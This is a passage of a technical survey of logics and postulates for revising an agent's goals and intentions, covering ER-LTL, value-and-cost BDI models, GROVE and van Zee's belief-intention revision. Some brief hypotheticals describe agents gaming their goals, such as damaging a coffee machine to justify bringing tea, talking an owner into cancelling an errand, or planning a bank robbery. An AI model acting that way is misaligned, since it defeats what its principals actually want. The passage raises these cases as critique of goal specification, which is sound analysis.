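Here g marks the overall goal and r is the label on p. The agent later learns that p need not hold when q does, so it adds the rule r : q. The goal is now equivalent to □(p ∨ q) ∧ ◇s. The original line has not changed, but it no longer requires p to hold all the time.

In another of Zhao's examples, a professor asks a robot to copy a document and fetch coffee, then learns that the coffee has sold out. If he labelled "coffee" with r, he can add r : tea, and the robot may bring either drink. If he adds r : ⊤, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true, the robot no longer has to fetch coffee. To replace coffee with tea altogether, he needs to have used a different label from the start. In N-LTL, he therefore has to choose the kind of exception before he knows what will go wrong.

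Baral and Zhao (2008), in *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals*, removed this restriction in a second language, ER-LTL, for "exceptions and revisions". Its rules have the form:

h : [r](f₁ ⇝ f₂)

This means that if f₁ is true, f₂ should normally be true too. The label r allows later rules to state exceptions to this one, and h is the label of the rule to which this one is itself an exception. (If h is g, the rule states a basic goal.) If someone adds the exception r : [r′](e ⇝ f₃), the two rules together amount to:

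(f₁ ∧ ¬e ⇒ f₂) ∧ (f₁ ∧ e ⇒ f₃)

The original requirement applies unless e is true, in which case f₃ replaces it. The user can set f₃ to ⊤ to waive the requirement, or to the negation of f₂ to reverse it.

Baral and Zhao's main example is about John, who sends an office agent for coffee and keeps remembering things:

| What John tells the agent | Rules he adds | What the agent should now bring |
|---|---|---|
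| Bring me coffee | g : [r₀](⊤ ⇝ ◇(coffee ∧ ◇back)) | Coffee |
| Tea will do if the coffee machine is still broken | r₀ : [r₁](⊤ ⇝ ◇([r₂](⊤ ⇝ coffee) ∧ ◇back)) and r₂ : [r₃](broken ⇝ tea) | Tea if the machine is broken, otherwise coffee |
| If the new machine has arrived, bring coffee | r₃ : [r₄](newMachine ⇝ coffee) | Tea only if the old machine is broken and there is no new one |
| If it has to be tea, set the machine to "very hot" and bring extra sugar | r₃ : [r₅](¬newMachine ⇝ hot ∧ ○(tea ∧ sugar)) | As before, but with the tea very hot and extra sugar |

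The symbol ○ means "in the next state", so the agent has to set the temperature just before it gets the tea. The third instruction is an exception to an exception. It refers to the rule about tea by the label r₃, so John does not have to repeat the earlier instructions.

The second instruction is less efficient. John's original rule has no label on the word "coffee", so he cannot make an exception to that word alone. The first rule he adds is an exception that always applies, and it restates the whole errand with a label on "coffee". In effect he has replaced his goal, although the old rule is still on the list. He could have avoided this only by foreseeing which part of the goal he might want to change and labeling it.

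A later exception doesn't automatically override an earlier one. Suppose John adds that he doesn't want tea in the afternoon, and attaches this to r₂, alongside the rule about the broken machine. On an afternoon when the machine is broken, both exceptions would apply, and the agent would have to bring tea and not bring it. To give the new rule precedence, John has to attach it to r₃, as an exception to the rule about tea. Similarly, to call off the errand, he has to attach a waiver to r₁, because the restated errand would still apply if he attached it to r₀.

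The agent also judges each condition when it gets the drink, and the goal doesn't restrict how the condition came about. If the agent can damage the coffee machine, damaging it and bringing tea satisfies the amended goal just as well as bringing coffee, so John would have to forbid the damage separately.

Unlike the 2005 request model, ER-LTL doesn't record who gave each rule, so anyone who can add a rule can waive John's request for coffee. The designer would have to control access to the list of rules by some other means. ER-LTL also gives the agent no way to refuse. The agent's goal is whatever the rules together specify, and it looks for a plan that satisfies them.

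Son, Pontelli and Baral (2012), in *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences*, handle conflicting goals by stating them as defaults, rules that apply unless something rules them out. For two incompatible goals, one default has the agent pursue the first if it can leave the second unfulfilled, and the other does the reverse. Any acceptable plan then achieves one of the two goals. With a longer list, each acceptable plan achieves a set of goals to which the agent could not add another. In their example, a traveller wants to get from New York to San Francisco both as fast and as cheaply as possible. If she cares equally about speed and cost, either the fastest plan or the cheapest will do. If she cares more about one, she needs to add a priority. Similarly, defaults without priorities would let the robot choose between its owner's errand and the visitor's.

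### Whether a rational agent must comply

Consistency doesn't determine which request the robot should accept. It rules out going to both the bank and the post office when there is time for only one, but all three rules meet that requirement. The robot has a reason to accept information from someone who knows, but it doesn't have the same kind of reason to accept a request. A request shows what someone wants, which gives an agent a reason to act only if it already cares about what that person wants.

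A robot may care about its owner's requests because of another goal. Suppose the designer gives it a top-ranked goal of carrying out every errand that its owner requests and does not later cancel. When the owner asks it to go to the bank, this goal is satisfied only in futures where the robot goes or the owner cancels. If the robot knows that the owner won't cancel, going to the bank becomes a chosen goal, without any special rule for adopting requests. Rationality then requires the robot to comply, but only because the designer chose the top-ranked goal. The designer also needs to word that goal carefully, because as it stands the robot could satisfy it by talking the owner into cancelling.

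Whether an agent should be designed to comply depends on its job. De Giacomo and Lespérance say that a virtual assistant would seem strange if it went out when its owner had suggested a film or tea, but that the same behaviour would make a virtual companion or game character more believable. They report that studies of people have found all sixteen styles in use, with F3 and F1 the most common. People therefore more typically keep to their own wishes than simply accept someone else's.

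They suggest that artificial agents might vary their styles in similar proportions. Such an agent could accept a request on Monday and refuse the same request from the same person on Tuesday. No one had yet measured how often people switch styles, so matching the proportions alone would not make the sequence of an agent's responses realistic.

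## Revising intentions by value, cost and least change

The rules for choosing between the robot's errands don't account for how much an errand achieves or what it costs. A ranked list of goals has a similar limitation, because one goal outweighs any number of goals below it. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) uses numbers instead. Its agent assigns values to its desires and costs to its actions, then chooses the intentions with the greatest value after costs. It chooses again when its beliefs, desires, values or costs change. If several choices are equally good, it takes the one closest to its previous intentions.

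### Value, cost and rational intentions

BDI stands for "belief, desire, intention". A BDI structure describes an agent's state of mind at one moment as S = ⟨B, D, I, v, (c, C)⟩:

- B is the agent's belief set, as in the AGM model.
- D is a finite set of desires.
- I is the set of intentions. Each is a *recipe* ⟨α, θ⟩ that the agent has chosen, meaning that it will do action α to achieve the goal θ.
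- v gives a value of zero or more to every set of desires. If one set logically implies another, it must be worth at least as much.
- c gives a cost of zero or more to every set of actions in C, the actions whose costs the agent knows. Adding an action to a set never makes it cheaper.

Because v and c apply to sets, two actions together may cost less than they would separately. The agent has a library R of recipes. Each recipe has a statement r(α, θ), which means that the agent can do α now and that doing it will make θ true. The agent need not believe all of these statements.

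The *benefit* of a set of intentions is the value of what it would achieve minus the cost of its actions:

ben(I) = v̄(goals(I)) − c(actions(I))

To calculate v̄, the agent supposes that it has achieved its goals, revises its beliefs accordingly and counts every desire it would then believe fulfilled, including those fulfilled as a side effect.

Grant and colleagues state five axioms:

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
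|---|---|---|
| A1 | B is consistent. | The agent's beliefs do not contradict one another. |
| A2 | r(α, θ) ∈ B for every ⟨α, θ⟩ in I. | It believes that it can carry out each intention. |
| A3 | goals(I) is consistent. | Its goals do not contradict one another. |
| A4 | B does not imply θ, for any θ in goals(I). | It does not try to achieve what it believes is already true. |
| A5 | No I′ ⊂ R that satisfies A2–A4 has a greater benefit than I. | It could not choose better intentions. |

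An agent that satisfies A1 to A4 is *weakly rational*, and one that also satisfies A5 is *rational*. Weak rationality is a much weaker condition, since an agent with consistent beliefs and no intentions satisfies it, however much that agent could achieve by acting.

### From Paris to London

In the main example, a man in Paris wants to visit a colleague in London, stop being hungry and have a good meal. The flight costs 500, and he can get to the airport by bus for 20 or by taxi for 50. Eating at home or buying a takeaway costs 20. The taxi would get him there early enough for a good meal, and the taxi and the meal together cost 90.

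At first he intends to take the taxi, eat at the airport and fly. Then his colleague promises to take him to a fine restaurant when he arrives. He can now have a good meal without paying for it, so the cheaper plans become more attractive:

| Plan | Cost | Value before the invitation | Benefit before | Value after | Benefit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, meal at the airport, flight | 590 | 1100 | 510 | 1100 | 510 |
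| Bus, takeaway, flight | 540 | 1035 | 495 | 1100 | 560 |
| Bus, meal at home, flight | 540 | 1035 | 495 | 1100 | 560 |
| Bus, flight | 520 | 1000 | 480 | 1060 | 540 |

Two plans now tie at 560. For such cases Grant and colleagues add a *parsimony* condition. Suppose the agent had the intentions I and is considering the rational set I′. It may adopt I′ only if, for every other rational set I″, one of the following is true:

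1. |I″ ∩ I| < |I′ ∩ I|
2. |I″ ∩ I| = |I′ ∩ I| and |I′| ≤ |I″|

The agent keeps as many of its old intentions as it can, and if several sets keep equally many, it chooses the smallest. In the example, both plans keep only the flight and each contain three intentions, so the theory allows either. Grant and colleagues have the traveller choose the takeaway.

They favour parsimony because changing less takes less effort and because other people can predict an agent more easily if it sticks to its plans. But the condition applies only to sets of intentions with exactly the same benefit. Suppose there had been no invitation and the taxi fare had gone up by 15. The taxi plan would then have tied with the bus plans at 495, and the traveller would have kept it. If the fare had gone up by 16, he would have changed two of his three intentions for a gain of 1. Bratman's theatregoer, by contrast, could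 reasonably ignore a higher ticket price.

Grant and colleagues place their account of intentions somewhere between decision theory, in which an agent optimizes before every action, and Martha Pollack's view that agents seldom reconsider their intentions. Their agent seems much closer to decision theory, because its past intentions only break ties between options, and exact ties will be rare if costs can be any real number.

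### Four ways to add an intention

An agent may also change its intentions because someone instructs it to adopt a new one. Grant and colleagues describe four basic ways to revise them, and the person giving the instruction specifies which to use. In each example below, the traveller starts with the bus, takeaway and flight, for a benefit of 560.

| Way | What changes besides the intentions | Example | New benefit |
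|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | His wife asks him to eat at home if that suits his plans. | 560 |
| B | The agent comes to believe that it can carry out the intention and stops believing that the goal is already achieved. | His wife asks him to buy their son a birthday present at the airport. | 580 |
| C | The cost of the action falls to zero. | His boss tells him to take a taxi. | 580 |
| D | The goal becomes a desire worth as much as all the agent's other desires together. | His boss tells him to ring a customer and set up a meeting. | 1610 |

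Way A works only if the new intention belongs to a set that is as good as the present one. The traveller swaps his takeaway for a meal at home because both plans have a benefit of 560. If eating at home had cost 21, he would have had to refuse.

The other three ways make the instruction rational by changing what the agent believes or values. Grant and colleagues accept that this may seem odd. They compare it to a company giving a worker new strategic priorities, and add that the instructor may have information the agent lacks. This is a good defence when the instruction is evidence. If the traveller's boss tells him to take a taxi, the company will probably pay, so the taxi would cost him nothing. His wife may know there is a gift shop at the airport.

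But the rules make the same changes when the instruction is not evidence. If there is no gift shop, the traveller still comes to believe he can buy a present and may rely on this false belief in other plans. If he thought he had already bought one, he gives up that belief too. The 2005 request model avoids this by separating requests from information, which an informer can pass on only if it is true.

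Way D can distort later choices. The traveller now values the meeting with the customer at 1100, the combined value of all his original desires. Suppose he then finds that he cannot both make the call and catch his flight. Staying in Paris to make the call and eat at home has a benefit of 1135 − 70 = 1065, while the trip without the call has a benefit of 560. He would therefore give up the trip to London to make the call, although his boss never said that the call mattered more than the trip.

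These changes also outlast the instruction. Grant and colleagues describe two ways to remove an intention. One changes only the intentions, and the other removes the agent's belief that it can carry out the intention. In their example, someone tells the traveller not to fly to London, and he stops believing that he can. Neither way restores a cost that an earlier instruction set to zero or removes a desire that it added, so someone would have to correct these separately.

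A more accurate method would be to leave the cost of the taxi unchanged and give the traveller a desire to do what his boss asks. The best taxi plan costs 30 more than the bus plan and achieves the same things, so he would take the taxi if obeying his boss were worth more than 30 to him. Grant and colleagues also have an operation for correcting a cost. When the boss reports a deal that cuts the taxi fare to 10, the traveller switches to the taxi for a benefit of 570, and his beliefs about costs remain true.

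They claim that ways C and D are always possible if the agent believes that it can carry out the intention and does not believe that the goal is already achieved. For D, the agent must also know what the action costs. Neither claim is quite right. Suppose a robot wants the window open, which is worth 10, and intends to press the opening switch at a cost of 1. It does not know whether the window is already open, and its owner then tells it to press the closing switch. Even if this costs nothing, closing the window has a benefit of 0, compared with 9 for opening it. The robot cannot intend both under A3, so closing the window is not rational, and no lower cost could make it rational because costs cannot fall below zero.

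Way D fails if the action costs more than the new desire is worth. If the call to the customer cost 1200, the traveller's benefit would fall from 560 to 460, so he would do better not to ring. Grant and colleagues say that their choice of value is arbitrary, so they could assign the meeting a higher one. That would solve this problem but make the distortion worse.

### How hard it is to find the best intentions

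Grant and colleagues prove that deciding whether a weakly rational agent could improve on its intentions is *NP-complete*. The agent can quickly check whether a proposed set of intentions is better, but no known method finds a better set quickly in every case.

Their proof is based on satisfiability, the problem of whether the variables in a logical formula can be made true or false so that the whole formula is true. For each variable the agent has one action that makes it true and one that makes it false, and doing both costs 1. The formula consists of several conditions. Meeting all of them is worth 1, and meeting only some is worth nothing. An agent with no intentions has a benefit of 0, and it can do better only if the formula is satisfiable. (The proof gives the agent no beliefs, so under A2 it could not intend anything. Adding the belief that it can perform each action solves this.)

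Confirming that a weakly rational agent is fully rational is co-NP-complete, because it requires showing that no better set exists. Grant and colleagues also consider whether a given intention is in every optimal set. They call this question co-NP-hard, though their proof shows that it is NP-hard. Either way, no known method answers it quickly in every case.

The results assume that the agent can revise its beliefs in a single step. This separates the difficulty of choosing intentions from that of revising beliefs, but in practice the agent would face both. Even checking a proposed set of intentions involves working out what follows from the agent's beliefs, which is a hard problem in propositional logic. The results also assume that a short sequence of simple calculations gives the value of any set of desires and the cost of any set of actions. Without this assumption, an agent with 40 desires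 would have to store over a trillion values.

An agent can always find the best intentions by trying every set of recipes, but each additional recipe doubles the number of sets. Grant and colleagues show with a small example why it is difficult to narrow the search. Suppose the assistant wants coffee and biscuits for her meeting. Each is worth 2 and costs 1 to order, and she believes that the coffee comes with biscuits, so she intends to order only coffee. A single change in her beliefs can lead to any of the four possible sets of intentions:

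- If she learns that the team already has coffee, she orders nothing.
- If she stops believing that the coffee comes with biscuits, she orders both.
- If she learns that the team already has biscuits, she still orders coffee.
- If she stops believing that she can order coffee, she orders biscuits.

### Is counting a good measure of change?

The parsimony condition treats all intentions as equally important. Suppose the assistant intends to use Room 6, order coffee from the canteen and print the agenda on the office printer. Something changes, and two new plans are equally good. One keeps Room 6 but uses a different caterer and printer. The other keeps the coffee order and the printer but moves the meeting to Room 8. The second plan keeps two intentions and the first only one, so the condition requires the assistant to move the meeting. But everyone else relies on the room, so moving the meeting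 makes the assistant less predictable to them, and predictability was a main reason for parsimony.

The result also depends on how she divides her intentions. If she had recorded the coffee and the printing as a single intention, each plan would have kept one old intention and replaced the other, so parsimony would have allowed her to stay in Room 6. Counting intentions also doesn't measure how much each one changes. Using a different printer counts as a complete replacement, just as cancelling the agenda and printing a poster would.

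One alternative is to accept that some changes cannot be compared. *Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each intend to do the same action, and a new directive requires exactly one of them to do it. One agent has to give up its intention, but there is no reason to choose either. The paper's revision operator therefore returns both solutions. This avoids an arbitrary choice during revision, but someone still has to choose between the solutions before the agents can act.

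### Goals without a time

Grant and colleagues deliberately leave time out of their model, which makes A3 and A4 too strict. The traveller wants to give his son the present the next day, so he should intend to fly home. But he would then have the goals of being in London and of not being in London, and A3 does not allow him to intend both. A4 also rules out the return flight, because he is in Paris when he makes his plans and already believes that he is not in London. Later theories avoid such conflicts by attaching dates to intentions.

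The outward flight has a similar problem. Its goal is "if he is at the airport, he is in London", where "if" is used to represent the order of events. But in classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. The traveller believes that he is not at the airport, so he already believes the conditional, and under A4 he cannot intend the flight. Taken literally, the axioms rule out the plan that the example presents as rational.

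The dinner invitation is affected too. The traveller learns from it that if he is in London, he will have a good meal. Since he believes that he is not in London, he already believes this conditional. Under the AGM postulates, revising by something one already believes changes nothing, so the invitation should not affect his plans. An operation that revised only his explicitly stated beliefs, without all their consequences, could take account of the invitation, but it would not solve the problem with the flight.

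### Changing the means before giving up the end

*Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents* (Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues, 2012) represents an intention as a plan with subgoals and alternative ways of achieving them. When two intentions conflict, the agent can therefore change how it pursues a goal instead of giving the goal up. The model does not compare intentions by value or cost, because programming languages for BDI agents generally have no way to specify either.

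In their example, an agent has $1,700 to buy a laptop and a printer. It has begun to buy a Sony laptop in a shop for up to $1,700. The printer will cost between $300 and $500, so the agent may not be able to afford both. If it could only drop intentions, it would have to give up the laptop or the printer, and the model would allow either. But it can instead buy a Lenovo in the shop for at most $1,000, or a laptop on the web for at most $800.

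The agent compares the possible sets of intentions in three steps:

1. It looks for sets that succeed in as many environments as possible. An environment specifies which outside events, such as price changes, occur as the agent acts. One set is better than another if it succeeds in every environment where the other does and in at least one more.
2. Among the best of these that have some chance of success, it prefers the sets that keep the most top-level goals.
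3. Among those, it prefers the sets that change its existing plans least.

With $1,700, the agent switches to the Lenovo. The Lenovo and the printer cost at most $1,500 together, so the agent can be sure of affording both. Buying on the web would be just as safe, but the agent would have to abandon its whole plan to buy from a shop, while switching to the Lenovo changes only the choice of laptop. With $1,400, the Lenovo might be too expensive, so the agent buys on the web. The parsimony condition counts whole intentions, so it would not distinguish between switching to the Lenovo and switching to the web.

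Despite this, the agent may drop a goal too readily, because it considers safety before the number of goals. Suppose it has only $1,250. The laptop on the web and the printer would together cost more than this only if both were near their highest prices. But the agent is certain it can afford either one alone, so it drops one of them. Shapiro and colleagues prove that if some non-empty set of intentions would succeed in every environment, then whatever set the agent adopts will do so too. An agent with one trivial intention that is certain to succeed would therefore drop an important one that would fail in a single, very unlikely environment.

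Shapiro and colleagues call such an agent cautious. They say that reversing the first two steps, an easy change, would produce a bold agent, which would keep more goals and hope for the best, but that either order can give counterintuitive results. With a value for each goal and a probability for each environment, the agent could weigh the risk. Shapiro and colleagues planned to add costs and values, and expected the model would then satisfy Grant and colleagues' postulates.

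### Choosing between whole courses of action

*GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, presents a later model that combines detailed plans with an optimal choice between them. Leask objects that Grant and colleagues treat each action as a single unit. Their agent cannot revise part of a plan, notice that carrying out one plan would make another impossible, or represent an action that fails.

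A GROVE agent chooses what to do in four steps:

1. For each goal, it works out every complete sequence of actions that would achieve it, including the actions for any subgoals.
2. It combines the sequences for different goals into *interleavings*, in which it may switch back and forth between goals. It may also leave goals out. It discards any interleaving in which one action would prevent a later one.
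3. It considers the interleavings that continue from what it has already done and are possible given its beliefs, and picks one whose remaining actions it most prefers.
4. It performs the next action, updates its beliefs and goals, and chooses again.

Suppose a cafeteria robot has one order for coffee and another for tea, and has just picked up a cup. If the customer cancels the coffee, the robot chooses an interleaving that begins with picking up a cup and continues with making tea, so it doesn't have to put the cup down and start again. The robot can also disregard earlier actions that no longer serve any of its goals, as it would have to if it had already poured the coffee.

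Leask proves that a GROVE agent is weakly rational in Grant and colleagues' sense. The agent also satisfies A5 if it ranks courses of action by benefit. A1 and A3 hold trivially because the agent's beliefs and goals are sets of simple positive statements, which cannot contradict one another. The model handles real conflicts by checking whether the agent can perform its actions in the order planned. If the world can change unexpectedly, A2 holds only in part. The agent always has a plan that it believes it can carry out, but it may fail to complete that plan.

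Putting actions in order partly solves the problem of the return flight. A GROVE agent immediately drops any top-level goal that it believes it has achieved, so a traveller in Paris could not have "be in Paris" as a separate goal for later. But he could have the goal of completing a trip, with a plan to reach London and then return to Paris. The agent may keep a subgoal that is already true if an earlier action in the plan will make it false.

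GROVE has no parsimony condition. Its agent compares only the actions still to come, so it tends to stick to a half-finished plan, which usually costs less to complete than a new one. Grant and colleagues' tie-breaker does not give the agent this reason to continue. This reason does not apply to a plan the agent has not started, even if other people have already arranged their day around it.

Considering every interleaving is impractical for an agent with many goals, so Leask also describes a *bounded* version that examines a random sample. The agent can look at only a fixed number of future actions before it has to act, and it aims for a good enough course of action, not necessarily the best. For example, if one in twenty interleavings is good enough, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The chance is lower when goals often conflict, because more of the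 sampled interleavings are impossible to carry out.

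## Revising beliefs and timed intentions together

Grant and colleagues' model leaves out time, so their traveller could not intend both to fly to London and to fly home. Other theories give each intended action a date and can therefore describe what an agent expects at each point as a result of its own plans. This makes beliefs and intentions depend on each other.

Suppose that on Friday a consultant decides to fly to London on Monday. She therefore expects to be in London on Tuesday, so she arranges to meet a client there. Her intention to fly has to fit her beliefs, since she could not rationally have formed it if she had thought there were no flights. But she believes she will be in London on Tuesday only because she intends to fly. If the airline cancels the flight, she has to give up the intention, then the belief that depended on it, and then the meeting that depended on the belief.

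A theory that puts all the consultant's beliefs in one set has McDermott's "Little Nell" problem, because she would already expect to be in London and so would see no need to fly.

### Strong and weak beliefs

In 2007, Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge proposed an early theory of how to revise intentions together with beliefs. Marc van Zee and colleagues, in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, describe it as similar to Rao and Georgeff's system, with separate representations of beliefs, desires and intentions and a module for practical reasoning. The 2007 theory distinguishes *weak beliefs*, which depend on the agent carrying out its intentions, from *strong beliefs*, which do not. The consultant's belief that there are flights on Monday is strong, and her belief that she will be in London on Tuesday is weak. Van Zee and colleagues object that the theory deals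 mainly with formulas and, unlike the main theorems about belief revision, does not link its revision rules to an ordering of possible worlds.

The theory in the 2020 paper builds on Yoav Shoham's 2009 proposal to treat intention revision as a problem of database management. A planner decides what the agent should do and sends its decisions to two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions. The databases only have to keep their contents consistent when the planner adds something, and they play no part in choosing goals or working out plans. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham developed this idea formally in 2010, and Icard and Pacuit also co-wrote the 2020 paper.

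In that paper an intention is a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent will do action a at time t. The agent can intend only one action for each time. The possible futures form a tree in which each branch is a path, and each step along a path is an action that takes the agent from one time to the next. The logic uses the following expressions:

- do(a)ₜ means that the agent does a at time t.
- pre(a, b)ₜ means that the precondition holds at time t for doing a and then b.
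- post(a)ₜ means that the result of a holds at time t.
- □₀φ means that φ is true on every path from now on, and ◇₀φ that it is true on at least one.

Strong beliefs are statements about the whole tree, built from formulas that begin with □₀ or ◇₀, together with everything that follows from them. Let SB be the agent's strong beliefs and I its intentions. Its weak beliefs are whatever follows from the strong beliefs and the assumption that it will do everything it intends:

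WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ | (a, t) ∈ I})

If Monday is time 0, the consultant's intention is (fly, 0). Her weak beliefs include do(fly)₀ and therefore post(fly)₁, which means that she is in London on Tuesday. The planner uses only her strong beliefs, which don't include that she will be in London, so she still has a reason to fly.

### When intentions fit beliefs

An agent that intends an action expects its results, but need not believe that its preconditions hold. Shoham required only that the agent not believe that they fail. The consultant may plan to fly without knowing whether there are seats left, but not if she believes that the flight is full. This requirement is weaker than Bratman's, which is that an agent's plans include adequate means to its ends. Van Zee and colleagues defend the weaker requirement, arguing that people often commit before they have worked out the details. They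 also think it would be wishful for someone who intends to present a paper at next year's conference to infer that the conference will accept it.

The logic blocks this inference by making a precondition sufficient for an action but not necessary. If it were also necessary, do(fly)₀ would imply pre(fly)₀, and the consultant would have to believe that there was a seat for her. But if she strongly believes that nobody flies without a seat, she will still weakly believe that she has one. Similarly, a researcher who intends to present a paper and knows that only accepted papers are presented will weakly believe that the conference will accept hers.

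Preconditions also have to hold jointly. The paper's main example is a household robot called Bobby, which can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both. Each purchase is possible, so checking the intentions one at a time would reveal no problem. For this reason, van Zee and colleagues give preconditions to whole sequences of actions. Their coherence condition is based on the formula:

Cohere(I) = ◇₀ ⋁ pre(aₛ, …, aₑ)ₛ

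Here s and e are the times of the first and last intended actions. The disjunction covers every sequence that has each intended action at its intended time and any actions in the gaps. Beliefs and intentions are *coherent* if SB does not imply ¬Cohere(I), which means that the agent's beliefs don't rule out carrying out all its intentions on a single path.

Coherence guarantees that the agent's weak beliefs are consistent, but the reverse is not true. Suppose the consultant believes that she has no ticket, and that having a ticket is the precondition for flying, but has no view on whether she could get on the plane without one. She can consistently believe that she will fly, yet her intention is not coherent. (The paper illustrates the point with Bobby's two purchases. There, however, Bobby's strong beliefs already rule out making both, so its weak beliefs are contradictory too.)

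### The postulates

The planner may send a new strong belief φ, a new intention i, or both. The agent first revises its strong beliefs without considering its intentions and then revises its intentions in light of the new beliefs.

For the first step, van Zee and colleagues use postulates R1 to R6, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon's 1991 restatement of the AGM postulates. This version represents a belief set by a single formula ψ. R1 corresponds to Success, R2 to Inclusion and Vacuity together, R3 to Consistency, and R4 to Extensionality. R5 and R6 require that, if revising by φ gives a result compatible with φ′, revising by φ and φ′ together gives the same beliefs as revising by φ and then simply adding φ′.

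The second step turns the intentions I into a new set I′, under five further postulates:

| Postulate | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | (ψ, I′) is coherent. | The agent's new intentions fit its beliefs. |
| P2 | If (ψ, {i}) is coherent, then i ∈ I′. | It adopts the new intention if that is possible on its own, even at the cost of all the old ones. |
| P3 | If (ψ, I ∪ {i}) is coherent, then I ∪ {i} ⊆ I′. | If everything fits, it keeps everything. |
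| P4 | I′ ⊆ I ∪ {i} | It adopts nothing else. |
| P5 | If I′ ⊂ I″ ⊆ I ∪ {i}, then (ψ, I″) is not coherent. | It drops nothing that it could have kept. |

P3 is redundant because it follows from P4 and P5. Van Zee and colleagues compare P5 to Grant and colleagues' parsimony condition, but P5 does not require the agent to keep as many intentions as possible. If one old intention conflicts with two others, the agent may keep either that one or the other two.

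P2 gives the newest instruction priority, like the latest-first rule for the office robot. Van Zee and colleagues follow the AGM practice of assuming that someone has already decided to accept the new item. This assumption matters in the story that introduces their robot, Bobby, whose owner asks it to buy ingredients at two o'clock and cook at six. At noon the owner's partner tells it to clean the house, which takes three hours, and there is no dinner. A robot that followed the postulates would detect the clash at noon, but under P2 it would still clean the house and drop the shopping. The owner would get dinner only if the planner had scheduled the cleaning for another time.

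### A cancelled flight

Suppose the consultant intends to fly on Monday, meet her client in London on Tuesday and file her expenses on Wednesday. She believes she can meet the client only if she flies, that is, □₀(do(meet)₁ → do(fly)₀). She has no strong belief about whether the flight will run, and she can file her expenses from anywhere. On Sunday the airline tells her it has cancelled the flight, so she revises by □₀¬do(fly)₀.

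| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Strong beliefs | No meeting without the flight | No meeting without the flight; no flight; so no meeting |
| Intentions | (fly, 0), (meet, 1), (file, 2) | (file, 2) |
| Weak beliefs about her plans | She will fly, be in London on Tuesday, meet the client and file her expenses | She will file her expenses |

The news contradicts none of her strong beliefs, because she had only assumed that she could fly. Under R2 she adds the news to those beliefs, and it follows that she cannot meet the client. P1 requires her to drop her intentions to fly and to meet the client, while P5 requires her to keep the one about expenses. Her belief that she will be in London followed from her intention to fly, so dropping that intention removes the belief without a separate rule.

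Now suppose she believes she could also get to London by train on Monday. After the cancellation the meeting is still possible, so P5 requires her to keep it. Her intentions and strong beliefs then imply that she will take the train. She therefore weakly believes this, although she has not formed an intention to take the train and her planner may not have considered it.

A similar inference can lead Bobby to believe it will rob a bank. Suppose it intends to buy food at time 0, and its owner tells it to buy cleaning equipment at time 2. It could afford both if it robbed a bank at time 1. The two purchases are therefore coherent, so Bobby adopts the second, and its weak beliefs include do(rob)₁. Van Zee and colleagues suggest giving Bobby the strong belief that it will not rob a bank on any path, and say that it will then reject the new intention. But Bobby can still afford the equipment alone,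 so P2 requires it to buy the equipment and give up the food. The suggestion also treats a forbidden action as an impossible one. Van Zee and colleagues accept that a later revision could remove the belief, and advise designers to leave out of the model any action that the agent should never take.

### News and instructions together

It makes a difference whether a new belief and a new intention arrive together or one after the other. In van Zee and colleagues' example, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then eat out. It learns that it won't be able to eat after seeing the dentist, and is also told to go to the cinema at the time planned for the meal.

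If the two messages arrive together, the agent gives up the meal and keeps the dentist appointment, because it can go to the cinema afterwards. If the news about eating comes first, the agent must choose between the dentist and the meal before it hears about the cinema. If it keeps the meal, it later gives up the meal for the cinema and is left with only the cinema.

By then the agent could go to the dentist, but P4 does not allow it to adopt an intention that is no longer in the database. Khan and Lespérance's optimizing agent would still have the dentist visit on its list. An agent that follows these postulates could lose fewer intentions this way by waiting for further messages before revising, though it can't always wait.

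### The representation theorem

A *representation theorem* describes a way of producing exactly the revisions that the postulates allow. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that an operation on beliefs satisfies R1 to R6 exactly when it works by ranking possible worlds, with the worlds compatible with the agent's present beliefs ranked highest. After learning φ, the agent believes whatever is true in all the highest-ranked worlds where φ is true.

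Van Zee and colleagues prove a counterpart for beliefs and intentions. Let Mod(φ) be the models in which φ is true, where a model is a tree with one of its paths marked as the actual one. A revision that turns (ψ, I) into (ψ′, I′) satisfies all the postulates exactly when there are a ranking ≤ψ and a selection function γ such that:

1. Mod(ψ′) = min(Mod(φ), ≤ψ)
2. I′ = γ_I(Mod(ψ′), i)

Katsuno and Mendelzon's result needed two changes to work in this logic. The first limits each revision to a fixed time t, which leaves only finitely many cases to distinguish. Without this limit, a single formula might not express everything the agent believes, because the future in this logic is infinite. The second change requires models that have the same tree up to t to have the same rank, whichever path is the actual one. Otherwise the result of a revision might depend on which actions the agent takes,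 and would then no longer be a set of strong beliefs.

The theorem is more informative about beliefs than about intentions. The ranking explains how the agent chooses its new beliefs. But the selection function only has to satisfy five conditions, P1 to P5 restated for models, so line 2 does not explain why the agent keeps one intention over another. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (2016) contains an earlier theorem that also uses an ordering for beliefs and a selection function for intentions.

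### One revision after another

The 2020 paper also covers repeated revision. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl observed in 1997 that the AGM postulates allow implausible results when an agent revises its beliefs repeatedly. They added four conditions. One is that if later information contradicts earlier information, the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have had without the earlier information. To apply these conditions, a model has to represent both the agent's beliefs and how plausible the agent finds the alternatives it doesn't currently believe.

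Van Zee and colleagues give an example of an operator that does this with numbers, where 0 is the most plausible. Suppose Bobby plans to buy food and then equipment, believes that it can afford both, and learns that it cannot:

| What Bobby can afford | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Either, but not both | 1 | 0 |
| Only the cheaper one | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 3 | 2 |

The operator subtracts the same amount from the rank of every case that fits the news, so that the most plausible of them reaches 0, and adds 1 to the rank of every other case. Bobby now believes it can afford either purchase but not both.

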